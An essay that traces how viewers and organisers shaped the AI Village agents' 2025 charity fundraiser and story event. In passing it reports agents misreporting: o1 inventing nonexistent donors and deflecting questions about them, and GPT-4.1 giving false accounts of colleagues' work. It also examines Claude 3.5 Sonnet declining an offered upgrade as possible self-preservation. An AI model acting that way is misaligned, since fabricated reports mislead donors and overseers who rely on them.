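# How viewers and organisers steered the projects of the AI Village agents

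## What the AI Village is and how people can influence its agents

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for a charity or putting on an event, while anyone can watch online. An agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, running in a loop with software that lets it operate a computer, send messages and keep notes. AI Digest, a small team that publishes explainers and demonstrations of what AI can do, has run the Village since April 2025. The team is a project of Sage, a US charity, according to AI Digest's 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*.

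The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who put it to Sage in August 2024. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the original proposal was to stream 100 agents, each with its own computer and each pursuing its own goal in its own way. AI Digest instead started with four agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. It gave all four the same goal, to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. AI Digest kept separate goals for each agent and a village of 100 on the list of plans it showed to donors.

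The four agents ran for about two hours each weekday. AI Digest has added new models as companies released them and has retired few old ones. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, counts 16 goals that AI Digest set for 19 models between April and December 2025. By June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents running four hours a day, according to its founder (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs, reports 27 agents and eight hours in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

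It matters who proposed each project because people read the agents' conduct as evidence of what AI systems would pursue if left free. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo, who backed the project with $100,000, calls it a qualitative benchmark for what autonomous agents can do and what they tend to do. Tekofsky argues that the agents' tendencies help to predict how more powerful agents might use their power. The conduct supports such predictions only if it comes from the agents. When agents spend a week on a good cause because a viewer proposed it, this is evidence that they go along with suggestions, but weak evidence of which cause they would have picked alone. Even where nobody proposed anything, there is only one run. Each model has one instance with one accumulated memory, so a habit may belong to the model or just to that instance's history.

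Readers can trace many of these influences through the public record. Visitors to the site can read the chat and each agent's reasoning and memory, and AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. The short narratives of each goal need more careful reading because Claude models write them and AI Digest warns that they might contain inaccuracies.

### What an agent sees before it acts

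Before each action, the Village's server assembles a prompt of text and images and sends it to the model. According to Binksmith, the prompt starts with text from the organisers that describes the agent's situation and the tools it can use, and reminds it of the current goal. Next comes the agent's memory, which is text the agent wrote earlier, followed by recent messages in the group chat, the agent's recent actions, the thoughts it produced while taking them, and a current screenshot of its computer. The model responds by picking one tool, for instance to click at certain coordinates, type, or send a message to the chat. The server carries out the instruction, takes a new screenshot and builds the next prompt.

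People can add text to nearly every part of the model's input. Organisers write the instructions and the goal. Anyone who can post in the chat can add to the recent messages, and anyone can send an email or publish a web page that may appear in a screenshot. The agent writes its own memory, but bases it on all this material.

The agents need a memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and hours of clicking would fill that space. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to use a tool named "consolidate". The agent writes down what it wants to keep from the session, the software appends this note to its memory, and a new session begins with the updated memory in the prompt. Once the memory passes a certain length, the agent has to rewrite all of it in a shorter form. AI Digest asks it to keep as much as it can and rejects versions that are far too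 short. The memory carries over from one goal to the next indefinitely. An agent that has forgotten something may come across it again in its files or in another agent's messages, or it can ask a second AI about a range of dates, and that AI sees the full chat transcript for the period.

The arrangement in 2025 was looser. Binksmith described it that summer in *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Agents added a line to memory after each chat message or computer session, and compressed the file when it grew too long. The organisers announced the goal once, in the chat, and did not repeat it in the standing instructions. The chat did not mark who was an organiser and who was a viewer, so a stranger's request and an organiser's instruction reached the model in much the same form. The agents had to learn from experience that Binksmith and his colleague Zak Miller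 could fix things, and Claude Opus 4 at one point kept a log of which chat members were helpful and which it should not trust.

A viewer's remark could also have a lasting effect. While the agents were trying to book a venue for an event in San Francisco, their emails went unanswered. Binksmith recalls a viewer suggesting that this was because messages signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" look like spam. The agents then adopted pseudonyms. OpenAI's o3 became Olivia Zhao, and the other agents began to call it Olivia even in their own chat, which venue managers would not see. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* mentions Olivia Zhao, which o3 used only "momentarily", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "Claude Sinclair" as examples of self-appointed names. The agents chose the names, but their reason for using pseudonyms seems to have come from a viewer, which the recap does not mention.

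AI Digest's *o1*, a profile of that model, shows how a suggestion from the chat could stay in an agent's memory. It reproduces the memory o1 had when it left the Village in April 2025, which begins with a statement that it replaces the previous memory entirely. Among the fundraising totals is a note that "ConvincingLark", a name from the chat, had proposed a 200% match on donations of up to $60. The offer had survived a complete rewrite of the memory, and it would appear in each new prompt, even days after the conversation, until o1 removed it.

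Kozobarich observes that repeated summarising preserves conclusions but drops the reasoning and doubts behind them. The origin of an idea can presumably be lost in the same way, so that an agent remembers a plan but not who suggested it. Organisers' corrections can also be lost. In a game with secret saboteurs, the agents voted out a colleague that had suffered a technical failure. An organiser told them the next day that the failure was real, but they let the vote stand, and one of them recorded the colleague as "falsely claiming platform issues".

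### How people reach the agents

The most direct way to influence the agents is to set their goal. Organisers usually set a new one on a Monday with a kickoff message in the chat, and every agent's prompt includes a reminder of the goal until it ends. Organisers also occasionally send messages to explain a fault or redirect agents that have drifted.

The organisers' steering does not always have the effect they intend, and accounts and tools can push agents toward one kind of work without anybody proposing a project. In the early months the agents kept writing Google Docs and struggling to share them, although they could have typed the text in their shared chat. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that when he pointed this out, the agents declared a ban on Google Docs and started writing documents in LibreOffice on their separate machines, where the others could not open them. He suspected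 that the habit came from the set-up, because AI Digest had given every agent a Google Workspace account and the prompt mentioned it.

The organisers also now require agents to request approval before contacting real people or posting on sites meant for humans, and they grant it when they expect the message to be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith adds that replies need no approval. Someone who writes to an agent first can therefore start a correspondence that the organisers do not screen in advance.

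Until the summer of 2025, viewers could influence the agents through the public chat. At the launch, Binksmith asked in *Introducing the AI Village* whether viewers would help or hinder the agents, and they did both. Within a week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken a viewer's suggestion to give its Twitter account a profile picture in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Other visitors got agents to make an Arkanoid game, watch cat videos and teach mathematics in Spanish. Tekofsky reports that AI Digest introduced chat moderation somewhat earlier than planned.

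After the organisers closed the chat to the public, people could still reach the agents through email and social media. Binksmith writes that the organisers could then be confident that any strategy was the agents' own invention, then corrects this to "probably". The agents browse the internet and have email addresses, and both people and outside AI agents sometimes send them advice or distractions. He describes such contact as infrequent and says that recent agents often do not read their email. These channels are much weaker than the chat, because a chat message appears in the agent's prompt without the agent having to look for it.

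People can also influence the agents without writing to them, by donating, buying something or subscribing to a newsletter. An agent that gains money or subscribers after an activity has a reason to continue it. Tekofsky calls the agents' later achievements in 2025 almost fully autonomous, but notes that Village viewers were often the audience and customers.

Viewers and organisers also give the agents hands-on help. In 2025, viewers coached agents through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and reminded them that they had no budget. One viewer offered to phone a library for the agents, which had no way to speak on a call. A human had to tell Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its thank-you email was failing because it had made up the address. Organisers withheld the agents' Google passwords because the livestream would have exposed them, so a locked-out agent had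 to find a person to log it back in.

One reader objected to this help in the comments on *My pitch for the AI Village*, complaining that people from AI-safety circles were acting as facilitators and undermining the test of whether agents could win over strangers by cold email. AI Digest mostly agreed, and said it was trying out the Village with the on-site chat switched off. It added that turning to sympathetic people is a sensible strategy, and that an agent that thinks of it unprompted shows something about how well it understands its own situation. That seems right, and it means that a helper's involvement reveals little about an agent unless we know whether the agent thought of asking for help.

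### Goal, sub-project, means and reward

How much credit an agent deserves depends on what the people around it supplied, and there are four things they can supply:

- The goal is the purpose that the work as a whole serves. In April 2025 this was raising money for a charity, and it came from the organisers.
- A sub-project is a particular piece of work, whether it serves the goal or leads away from it. The profile picture served the fundraiser. The cat videos did not.
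- The means are whatever the agents need in order to carry out work they have already taken up, such as an account, a solved CAPTCHA, a phone call or a correct fact.
- The reward is what comes back if the work succeeds: donations, sales, subscribers, people turning up, thanks.

Viewers can help agents carry out a project without influencing which project they choose. For example, one viewer offered to ring the library, which Claude Opus 4 had already proposed. By contrast, the mascot for the same event was a viewer's idea, and Claude Opus 4 quickly began designing a character named Kibo-chan. The drawing is evidence of the model's artistic ability, which was limited judging by AI Digest's remarks on the agents' art, but it is poor evidence that the model would have wanted a mascot without the suggestion.

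Some contributions fall under more than one heading. ConvincingLark's offer was a reward, but it also suggested a sub-project, because a fundraiser can advertise a matching offer. The advice about spam concerned means, as a way to get answers from venues, but it also changed how the agents presented themselves to outsiders and then what they called each other.

Rewards are the hardest of the four to interpret, because donors and customers rarely give their reasons. A reader of *Season recap of the village*, the copy of Tekofsky's first recap on the forum LessWrong, asked how much of the charity money came from people who knew the fundraisers were bots and found it funny. AI Digest could not say, and had no prediction about whether anonymous humans would have raised more or less.

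## The 2025 charity fundraiser with viewers in the chat

The Village's first goal, the charity fundraiser, ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025. The organisers did not name a charity, a method or a sum, so the agents had to work these out in a chat room that any viewer could join.

### Choosing the charities

The agents searched the web and wrote documents, and o1 made a spreadsheet comparing the candidate charities. GPT-4o at first favoured the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's profile *GPT-4o*. The group settled on Helen Keller International, a non-profit that gives vitamin A supplements to young children. Binksmith wrote a week later that the agents had deliberated a great deal, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's narrative of this goal on AI Digest's site describes the deliberation as brief.

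The agents seem to have chosen Helen Keller International because of its cost per life saved. On the first day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited a figure of $3,500 for each life saved through vitamin A. The agents were drawing on GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Neither account mentions a viewer arguing for Helen Keller International, so the agents probably made the choice themselves, although they adopted GiveWell's judgement of what makes a charity good.

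The agents then aimed to raise $3,500. Their appeal on the charity fundraising website JustGiving, *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, gives $3,500 as the cost of saving a child's life, which is presumably where the target came from.

The agents added a second charity, Malaria Consortium, for supporters in the European Union who could not donate to the first campaign because of restrictions on cross-border donations, according to its JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*. They set its target at $3,500, bringing the combined target to $7,000. GPT-4o left the Village on 15 April and its last memory lists both charities, so the agents must have added the second within two weeks.

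It is less clear who prompted it. A reference to supporters who are unable to donate suggests that somebody had tried and complained, and the chat was the easiest place to complain, though an agent could have read about the restrictions while setting up the first page. Neither the fundraising page nor the narrative identifies such a person. The agents came up with the remedy and chose the charity if a viewer only reported that the payment had failed, but they merely agreed if a viewer asked for a malaria charity that takes European donations. Researchers could probably settle this with AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains the chat messages with their speakers and times. For now, we can say only that difficulties with the reward led to a new sub-project and that the need came from donors.

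### What viewers' messages did

Much of the ordinary fundraising work was not, as far as the records show, suggested by a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the first JustGiving page, opened a Twitter account, held a question-and-answer session there, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways to do good.) The agents divided the social media platforms among themselves. o1 got Reddit and tried to build up a reputation there by commenting, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. GPT-4o drafted a plan to thank donors with a mention on social media when the total reached $500, personal emails at $1,000 and virtual meetings at $2,500.

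A viewer's idea for a Studio Ghibli profile picture gave the agents a whole sub-project. The person who corrected an invented email address contributed less, supplying one missing fact and playing no part in choosing the project. According to Tekofsky, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already decided to thank the donors, because thanks are known to bring in further donations, and had drafted the whole message before it made up an address to send it to. Tekofsky does not specify whether this person was a viewer or a member of staff.

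Advice about how to work could also take up an agent's time. Zak Miller of AI Digest suggested closing unused browser tabs and programs to keep the computers running well. GPT-4o recorded the suggestion in its memory under his name, and closing tabs became one of its regular activities. This is one of the few cases where an agent's memory records where an idea came from.

Some advice did not work. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an "I'm not a robot" box while trying to open a JustGiving account, viewers told it that ticking the box was its own decision. AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another profile with a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the agent trying several times and concluding each time that it could not complete the check. Tekofsky writes that the Claude models refused to tick such boxes. The two accounts differ on whether the agent was unable or unwilling.

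The diversions started on the first day. At 18:42 on 2 April, 19 minutes after Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited the cost of saving a life, a viewer named PracticalSlug asked o1 to play the word game Wordle. o1 agreed and guessed "CRADH", which is not a word.

Most of the other diversions have no recorded date, but we can narrow some of them down from when the agents came and went:

- GPT-4o tried to download a Pokémon emulator, which was a troll's request, before it left on 15 April.
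- Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos and looked into the connection between effective altruism and EA Sports before it left on 24 April. EA Sports is a video game brand. It has nothing to do with the movement except the initials.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote mathematics exercises in Spanish for a viewer's daughter some time between its arrival on 24 April and the end of the fundraiser on 9 May.
- The four-day itinerary for a viewer's trip to Warsaw and the attempt at an OnlyFans page could fall anywhere in the 38 days.

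The OnlyFans attempt is hard to classify. Tekofsky attributes the idea to people in the chat, and the site is best known for sexual content. But OnlyFans also brings in money through subscriptions, so a viewer could have presented the page as a way to raise funds, which would have made it look like part of the agents' job. Similarly, GPT-4o's memory records that it considered a "Soyjak" website for outreach and found it unsuitable for a professional campaign. Soyjaks are mocking internet cartoons. The idea looks like a viewer's prank, though the memory does not record whose idea it was.

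Agents refused some requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built an Arkanoid game, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to its profile, politely declined to play Arkanoid or write controversial tweets. The profile also describes it as "always redirecting to the mission", which cannot be right, since it also watched cat videos. It did so because somebody asked, so this is not evidence of an interest in cats. Still, the refusals show that an agent sometimes weighed a request against its goal. Overall, Tekofsky judges that the agents mostly stayed on target. None of the diversions seems to have grown into a lasting project, even though the organisers had stated the goal only once.

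The effects of praise and donations are harder to trace than those of requests, because praise and donations do not specify what an agent should do next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a list of donors in its memory with the messages they had left, such as "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!". These messages would have been in the model's context each time it chose an action, but the praise was general, and there is no sign that the agent changed its work because of it. The agent did count the donations, and four of the last five computer sessions in its profile, all on 23 April, were for checking the JustGiving pages.

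The work most likely to have been influenced by praise is a series of tweets by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a corporate parody in which the heads of a mosquito company panic because people are donating to prevent malaria. The narrative on AI Digest's site calls this the agents' most successful campaign by engagement, but gives no figures. It quotes one tweet from 6 May, three days before the end. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may well have written more of these tweets because it saw likes and replies in a screenshot. To show this, we would need to know which tweets drew a response, whether the agent noticed, and whether it then wrote more in that style. The narrative does not give that sequence or identify who first had the idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also been tweeting regularly since the first week, so it did not need praise to keep tweeting.

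### Moderation and the ban on documents

The chat opened without moderation, and Tekofsky mentions the decision to add it early right after describing the OnlyFans attempt. The recap gives no date for the change and does not describe what the moderators removed, so we cannot compare the agents' conduct before and after. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics lessons show that viewers could still divert an agent more than three weeks in. Moderation may have done little to prevent such requests, since a parent asking for exercises is not abusing the chat.

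Binksmith later defended the open chat by saying that the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed close guidance to make any progress. That guidance makes the fundraiser a poor test of autonomy, but without it viewers might have had much less to watch.

In these weeks the organisers mostly steered the agents away from paperwork. The agents spent much of their time on Google Docs, progress trackers and reports until staff urged them to do something else. According to Tekofsky's recap, the agents believed until Day 35 that they were all using the same computer. This may help to explain the switch to LibreOffice that Binksmith described to The Cognitive Revolution. If the switch happened before then, saving a file locally would have seemed to the agents a good way to share it.

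Once the agents stopped writing documents as requested, Tekofsky reports, they often did not know what to do to achieve their aims, or were easily distracted by viewers. The organisers had told them what to stop doing but not what to do instead, and viewers offered many suggestions. The habit of writing documents persisted, however. On the last day, according to the narrative, the agents still had coordination documents that nobody could open, and they eventually posted their updates in the chat, as Binksmith had recommended.

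### Who gave the money

On 9 May the agents published a final appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *🚨 Last Chance to Make a Difference! 🚨*. By then they had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 supporters for Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28.3% of their $7,000 target. Tekofsky's recap gives the same amounts.

The money came in unevenly. The earlier totals below are from Binksmith's post and from the agents' memories, which may have been slightly out of date when the agents left.

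| Date in 2025 | Total raised | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 April | $300 | Binksmith's launch post |
| By 15 April | $355 | GPT-4o's last memory |
| By 16 April | $400 | o1's last memory |
| 23 April | $1,678 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's last memory |
| 9 May | $1,984 | The agents' final appeal |

If these notes are roughly right, almost two thirds of the money arrived in about a week in the middle of April. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic is a little off, as the amounts it lists for the two charities add up to $1,704, but the error barely affects this estimate. The two pages then had about 20 supporters between them, so a couple of generous people could have caused the jump, which the recap doesn't explain. The mosquito tweet of 6 May came much too late to contribute. Everything the agents did after 23 April, including the tweets, brought in about $300.

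People have turned the result into an hourly wage. The recap counts 60 hours of running time, and there were four agents at a time:

$1,984 / (4 agents × 60 hours) ≈ $8.27 per agent-hour

The number of hours is a bit uncertain. AI Digest's timeline lists 66 hours for the same goal, which would lower the figure to about $7.52. GPT-4o was also inactive for part of the time it was supposed to be working.

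The larger problem with the hourly figure is that it divides the donations by the agents' time, as if that time alone had produced them. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, writes that the people watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025. They had come to see an unusual experiment, could talk to the agents while it ran, and could give money to see what happened next. AI Digest, not the agents, had built the site and found the audience.

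Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of donors to Malaria Consortium supports Tekofsky's account. Two of the four donors listed, ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, were almost certainly viewers, because their names combine an adjective and an animal, like the chat names PracticalSlug and ConvincingLark. A third donor left the message praising the agents, so they at least knew that agents were raising the money. The fourth left no message.

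The agents also advertised that they were AIs. On the Malaria Consortium page they introduced themselves as a team of AI agents and invited people to join a "pioneering AI-led fundraising effort". o1 tried to send the Swiss newspaper Blick a press release with a subject line announcing an AI-led fundraiser. This was a sensible way to attract attention, and it may have been the agents' own idea. But it meant donors were partly paying for the novelty, and a second fundraiser would be less novel. More capable agents raised only $510 in 2026, after the public had lost access to the chat.

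We cannot fill the gaps by asking the agents where the money came from. When Binksmith asked o1 about its strategy and its "major donors", o1 claimed to have three philanthropists and a family foundation, according to AI Digest's profile of the model. When people in the chat grew sceptical of these donors, who did not exist, o1 replied that it was not at liberty to confirm any identities.

To estimate what the agents earned unaided, we would need to know how much came from strangers who found the appeal through the agents' own outreach. We would then have to subtract what donors would have given to charity anyway and the cost of running the models. Accounting for viewers' help in the chat would lower the estimate further, while accounting for the time they wasted would raise it, since agents without viewers would not have spent time on Wordle. Nobody has published these figures, and $8.27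 could be far from the actual amount.

### The declined upgrade and the pauses

During these weeks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down an upgrade and GPT-4o kept pausing itself. Both episodes look at first as if the agents had wishes of their own.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted much the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did them worse, so a viewer eventually asked whether it wanted to be upgraded. It refused and, in Tekofsky's words, promised "to do better and grow as a person". Its profile quotes the reply "I'm comfortable continuing as Claude 3.5 Sonnet", followed by remarks about good working relationships and its contribution to the fundraiser.

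This reply is weak evidence of a desire to survive. The viewer brought up the subject and offered a choice, and a language model will produce some answer to such a question. If the agent had said yes, we could just as easily have read that as ambition or as devotion to the charity. The reply also resembles what a loyal employee might say in a novel, and the model was trained on many novels. The answer had no consequences, because the viewer had no power to replace any agent. We also have only one answer to one wording of the question. If the viewer had asked whether the team would raise more money with a better model, the agent might have agreed to go.

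The agent's later behaviour also supports this. The organisers replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 April. The day before, three of its sessions had titles describing a final check of the donations "before transition". It evidently knew it was leaving and spent its last half hour verifying totals. There is no report of it trying to stay.

The agents had a "pause" function, and in the first week GPT-4o used it for a few seconds, then for a minute, and then for 12 hours. The last pause began just as the day's run was starting, and because the Village ran for only about two hours a day, GPT-4o missed the whole day. Binksmith wrote at the time that the team did not know what was going on, and Tekofsky's later recap has no explanation either. According to the profiles, GPT-4o was active for 18 hours over 12 days, compared with 30 hours over 13 days for o1. The organisers replaced GPT-4o with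 GPT-4.1 on 15 April.

GPT-4o's pauses are better evidence of something that came from the agent. They were actions, repeated on several days, that worked against the organisers' goal, and no account mentions anyone asking for them. A viewer's question is enough to explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet spoke about upgrades at all, but the pauses have no such obvious trigger.

People may also have influenced GPT-4o's pauses, though less obviously. On the first day Miller told GPT-4o to stop using the computer. It obeyed at once and announced that it was not using the computer "as requested". GPT-4o was unusually compliant, so it could have kept obeying long after Miller had stopped caring if a trace of the instruction stayed in its memory. Tekofsky also mentions, jokingly, that people in the chat reminded the agents to take breaks. The recap does not connect either of these to the pauses, but they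 make it risky to rule out human influence.

The software may also explain the pauses. At every step GPT-4o had to pick one of its tools, and it was very bad at using most of them. It spent several sessions stuck on the screen for creating a PIN for a cryptocurrency wallet, and it kept opening a drawing program when it meant to check its email. Pausing may have been the only tool that reliably worked. Once it had paused a few times, its record of earlier actions would have made another pause look normal. The same process could explain why the pauses grew longer, since a program that waits for something and finds no change often waits longer the next time. GPT-4o may have been waiting for a colleague or a new request.

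Neither explanation involves the agent wanting a rest. Even if we could rule out every human influence, we would know only that GPT-4o tended to pause in this set-up, and we would still need a reason to call that a wish. The names people gave the behaviour don't give us that reason. Tekofsky writes that GPT-4o "went to sleep" and was the team's slacker, which describes the pauses as if we already knew what they were.

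GPT-4o's successor, GPT-4.1, stayed active but produced false reports about the other agents' work and abandoned tasks halfway, and the organisers eventually prompted it to go to sleep. Someone who saw only that it had gone quiet might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's models tend to pause on their own. For GPT-4o, the dataset lists pauses and human messages as separate events, in order, so a researcher could check what people had written before the first pause and what the agent wrote in its memory afterwards.

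## The 2025 story event: a goal the agents were said to have chosen

For their second goal, the agents wrote an interactive science fiction story and tried to gather 100 people to celebrate it. Tekofsky's recap for AI Digest, published in the project's newsletter as *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, opens by saying that four agents "chose a goal", and Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that they had decided on it themselves. Kokotajlo writes more guardedly in *My pitch for the AI Village* that the agents chose the goal "in consultation with their human creators". The consultation took place in the week after the fundraiser, and we can follow most of it.

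### How the agents arrived at the goal

The fundraiser ended on Friday 9 May 2025, and the agents kept running over the weekend without staff. AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5, covers that weekend. The agents were by then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They confirmed the donation totals, wrote a six-section final report and began planning a project called "One-Million-Reach".

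o3 created folders for the project, including one for archived material, and a sheet for assigning tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted email templates, posts for a social media calendar and an agenda for the first phase. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not open the shared drive, so it sent slogans through the chat, such as "Amplifying Impact, One Million Strong", along with week-by-week plans for two meme campaigns. "The Spark" was about single actions growing into a movement, and "Agent Power" was about AI agents working together.

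One-Million-Reach is the closest the agents came that spring to setting their own goal. The name suggests an audience of a million people, but the narrative does not mention what the agents wanted to tell them. The plan resembles the fundraiser, but without a charity. The agents' memories were full of five weeks of campaigning, so they may have just kept campaigning. A viewer could have suggested the project, since the chat was still open, but the narrative does not mention one doing so. Later accounts do not mention the plan, and nobody seems to have rejected it.

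On Monday 12 May the organisers gave the agents a holiday until the next goal. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, another narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 started a hunt for odd Wikipedia articles, which lasted about 12 minutes. o3 then proposed that the agents take turns writing a very short story. They kept going for the rest of the day and into the next. The story began with four digital friends discovering a portal. When Binksmith came into the chat on Tuesday, the story had reached sentence 154 and was about "Cosmic Resonance Lattices".

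Binksmith asked the agents to discuss their next big goal and passed on some ideas from viewers. The agents could make a website about AI safety, play Pokémon, build a piece of interactive fiction or organise an event for 100 people. According to the narrative, the event was Binksmith's favourite. He had presumably said so in the chat, where the agents could read it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he also shared some of the considerations the organisers would use to choose a goal.

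Tekofsky writes that when the organisers asked the agents what they wanted to do, the agents were excited about creating an interactive story together. The organisers "gently pointed out" that this might be slightly underwhelming for a team of the most advanced models. The agents then proposed combining the story with the 100-person event, which Tekofsky traces to a suggestion on Twitter. They settled on this on Wednesday 14 May and came up with a slogan for it. On Thursday Binksmith posted a slightly shorter version as the official goal, "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person", and invited the agents to request edits.

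| Part of the goal | Who contributed it |
|---|---|
| Writing a story together | o3, which started the story game on 12 May |
| Making the story interactive | Viewers had suggested it, though the agents may also have thought of it |
| Gathering 100 people in person | Somebody on Twitter suggested it, and Binksmith favoured it |
| Making the event a celebration of the story | The agents, after the organisers' remark about a story alone |
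| The wording | The agents, with a small cut by Binksmith |

The second row is uncertain because the accounts don't make the order of events clear. If the agents asked for an interactive story before Binksmith showed them the list, they and a viewer had the same idea independently. If they asked afterwards, they were picking two items from a list of four. Binksmith's description favours the second reading, since he said the agents had ideas of their own but ended up "gluing together" suggestions from fans.

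The agents did choose the event over Pokémon and the website, and no account describes an organiser ordering them to hold an event. But they chose from ideas that people had given them, they could see an organiser's preference, and they revised their first answer after the organisers expressed doubts about it. AI companies train these models to be helpful, so we would expect them to follow such a hint whether or not the event appealed to them.

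The story is better evidence of the agents' own tendencies. o3 started the game before anyone had offered a list, and the agents kept the story in their plan even after the organisers had called it underwhelming. Binksmith describes writing fiction as something like a language model's favourite activity. In September 2025 the organisers asked the agents to take personality tests, and the AI Digest timeline describes them spontaneously starting another shared story, "AI Village Chronicles". This is not an independent case, because some of those agents had worked on the first story and may have remembered it, but it suggests that they would write fiction together without much encouragement.

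There is no similar evidence for the event. The agents' own weekend plan had been to reach people online, where they could at least post messages. They had no money or voices and could not visit a venue, so gathering 100 people in one place used very few of their abilities.

### From a paid venue to a public park

The agents had little trouble with the writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet outlined a story called "Resonance" the day they chose the goal, taking some of its vocabulary from the sentence game. The hero, Elian, lives in a city whose government secretly harvests energy from its citizens. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenes in the chat, with three points where the audience would vote on what happened next, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned the scenes into slides.

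Binksmith's request to stop using Google Docs seems to date from 14 May, and the next day GPT-4.1 was struggling to make slides in LibreOffice. By then the agents had known for more than a week that they had separate computers, so confusion about this cannot explain the switch.

o3 took charge of finding a venue. It found three places in the San Francisco area for between $460 and $920, as well as free rooms at the public library. When somebody asked how the agents would pay, o3 mentioned "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith replied that no such card existed, and the agents switched to plans for crowdfunding and ticket sales.

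Binksmith recalls that the agents also made up a $2,000 budget and ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets by wheelchair access and audio equipment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered negotiations with one venue before finding out that it cost $7,500. Tekofsky counts only eight emails to venues in 26 days, including one from o3.

Viewers helped with the search. Claude Opus 4, which had joined in late May, proposed the Oakland library and concluded that somebody would have to phone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the organisers to ask them to call, and ten minutes later a viewer offered to do it instead. While working out what to say, the viewer noticed that the agents could book online. The agents started to do so, but also tried to open accounts with several phone and video services in case they needed to call other venues and nobody offered to help. o3 insisted that it could make the calls itself.

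The agents asked to hold the event at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley with close ties to the AI-safety community, but Lighthaven declined. In the comments on *My pitch for the AI Village*, someone involved in the decision said this was largely because hosting the event there "felt more fake" than using a mainstream venue, and also because it wasn't a very good deal. Binksmith replied that the agents would be very unlikely to contact Lighthaven once the on-site chat was off, because nobody would be there to suggest it. The idea of asking sympathetic people had therefore probably come from viewers as well.

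The organisers ended the search for a venue on 10 June, eight days before the event. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), Binksmith told the agents to stop spending time on venues, pick a public park without getting a permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately selected Dolores Park in San Francisco. Tekofsky dates the instruction to "day 20", which matches 10 June if we count only weekdays from the day the agents chose the goal.

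Telling the agents to use a park was probably the most important human contribution to the event after the idea itself. It removed all the fees, permits and deadlines they had kept running into, including one hall's requirement to apply 30 days ahead. They might have thought of a park eventually, but they had spent almost four weeks without settling on one. Accounts differ in how much of this they include. Tekofsky describes the intervention openly. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that he "just suggested" a park. Kokotajlo's essay says only, in a footnote, that the agents failed to secure a venue in time and ended up in Dolores Park, which makes the park sound like their own fallback.

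Once the location was settled, the agents made several sign-up forms, none of which the public could open at first. o3 kept posting incomplete links because it typed them from memory, and viewers eventually taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V. When somebody outside the team told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the form was broken, the agent went to fix it. On 16 June the agents thought nobody had signed up, until Claude Opus 4 checked the form and found eight responses.

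These viewers only helped the agents pursue the goal, but their help may have determined whether anyone came, because the event would have been very hard to attend with a broken form and no correct link.

### The evening of 18 June

The organisers told the agents that they would supply someone to livestream the event, but that the agents had to find a person to run it. Claude Opus 4 emailed the request to two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had meanwhile posted it on Twitter, where Larissa Schiavo saw it on 17 June and volunteered. She worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration.

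In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo writes that she was vaguely aware of the Village but had not heard about the event. She was mostly curious, but also thought it would be good to have a low-stakes precedent of a person earnestly helping AI agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied to her within 15 minutes with the time, place and job description. When she did not answer at once, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and, after 17 minutes, considered an urgent follow-up. Her next three emails went unanswered because the agents had stopped running for the day.

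On the day, the agents came online at 6 p.m. instead of their usual 11 a.m., so the organisers must have moved the session. Schiavo received the slides at 6:08, less than an hour before the event, along with two posters and a QR code that did not work. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection because phone reception in the park is poor. A friend of the Village's developers ran the livestream.

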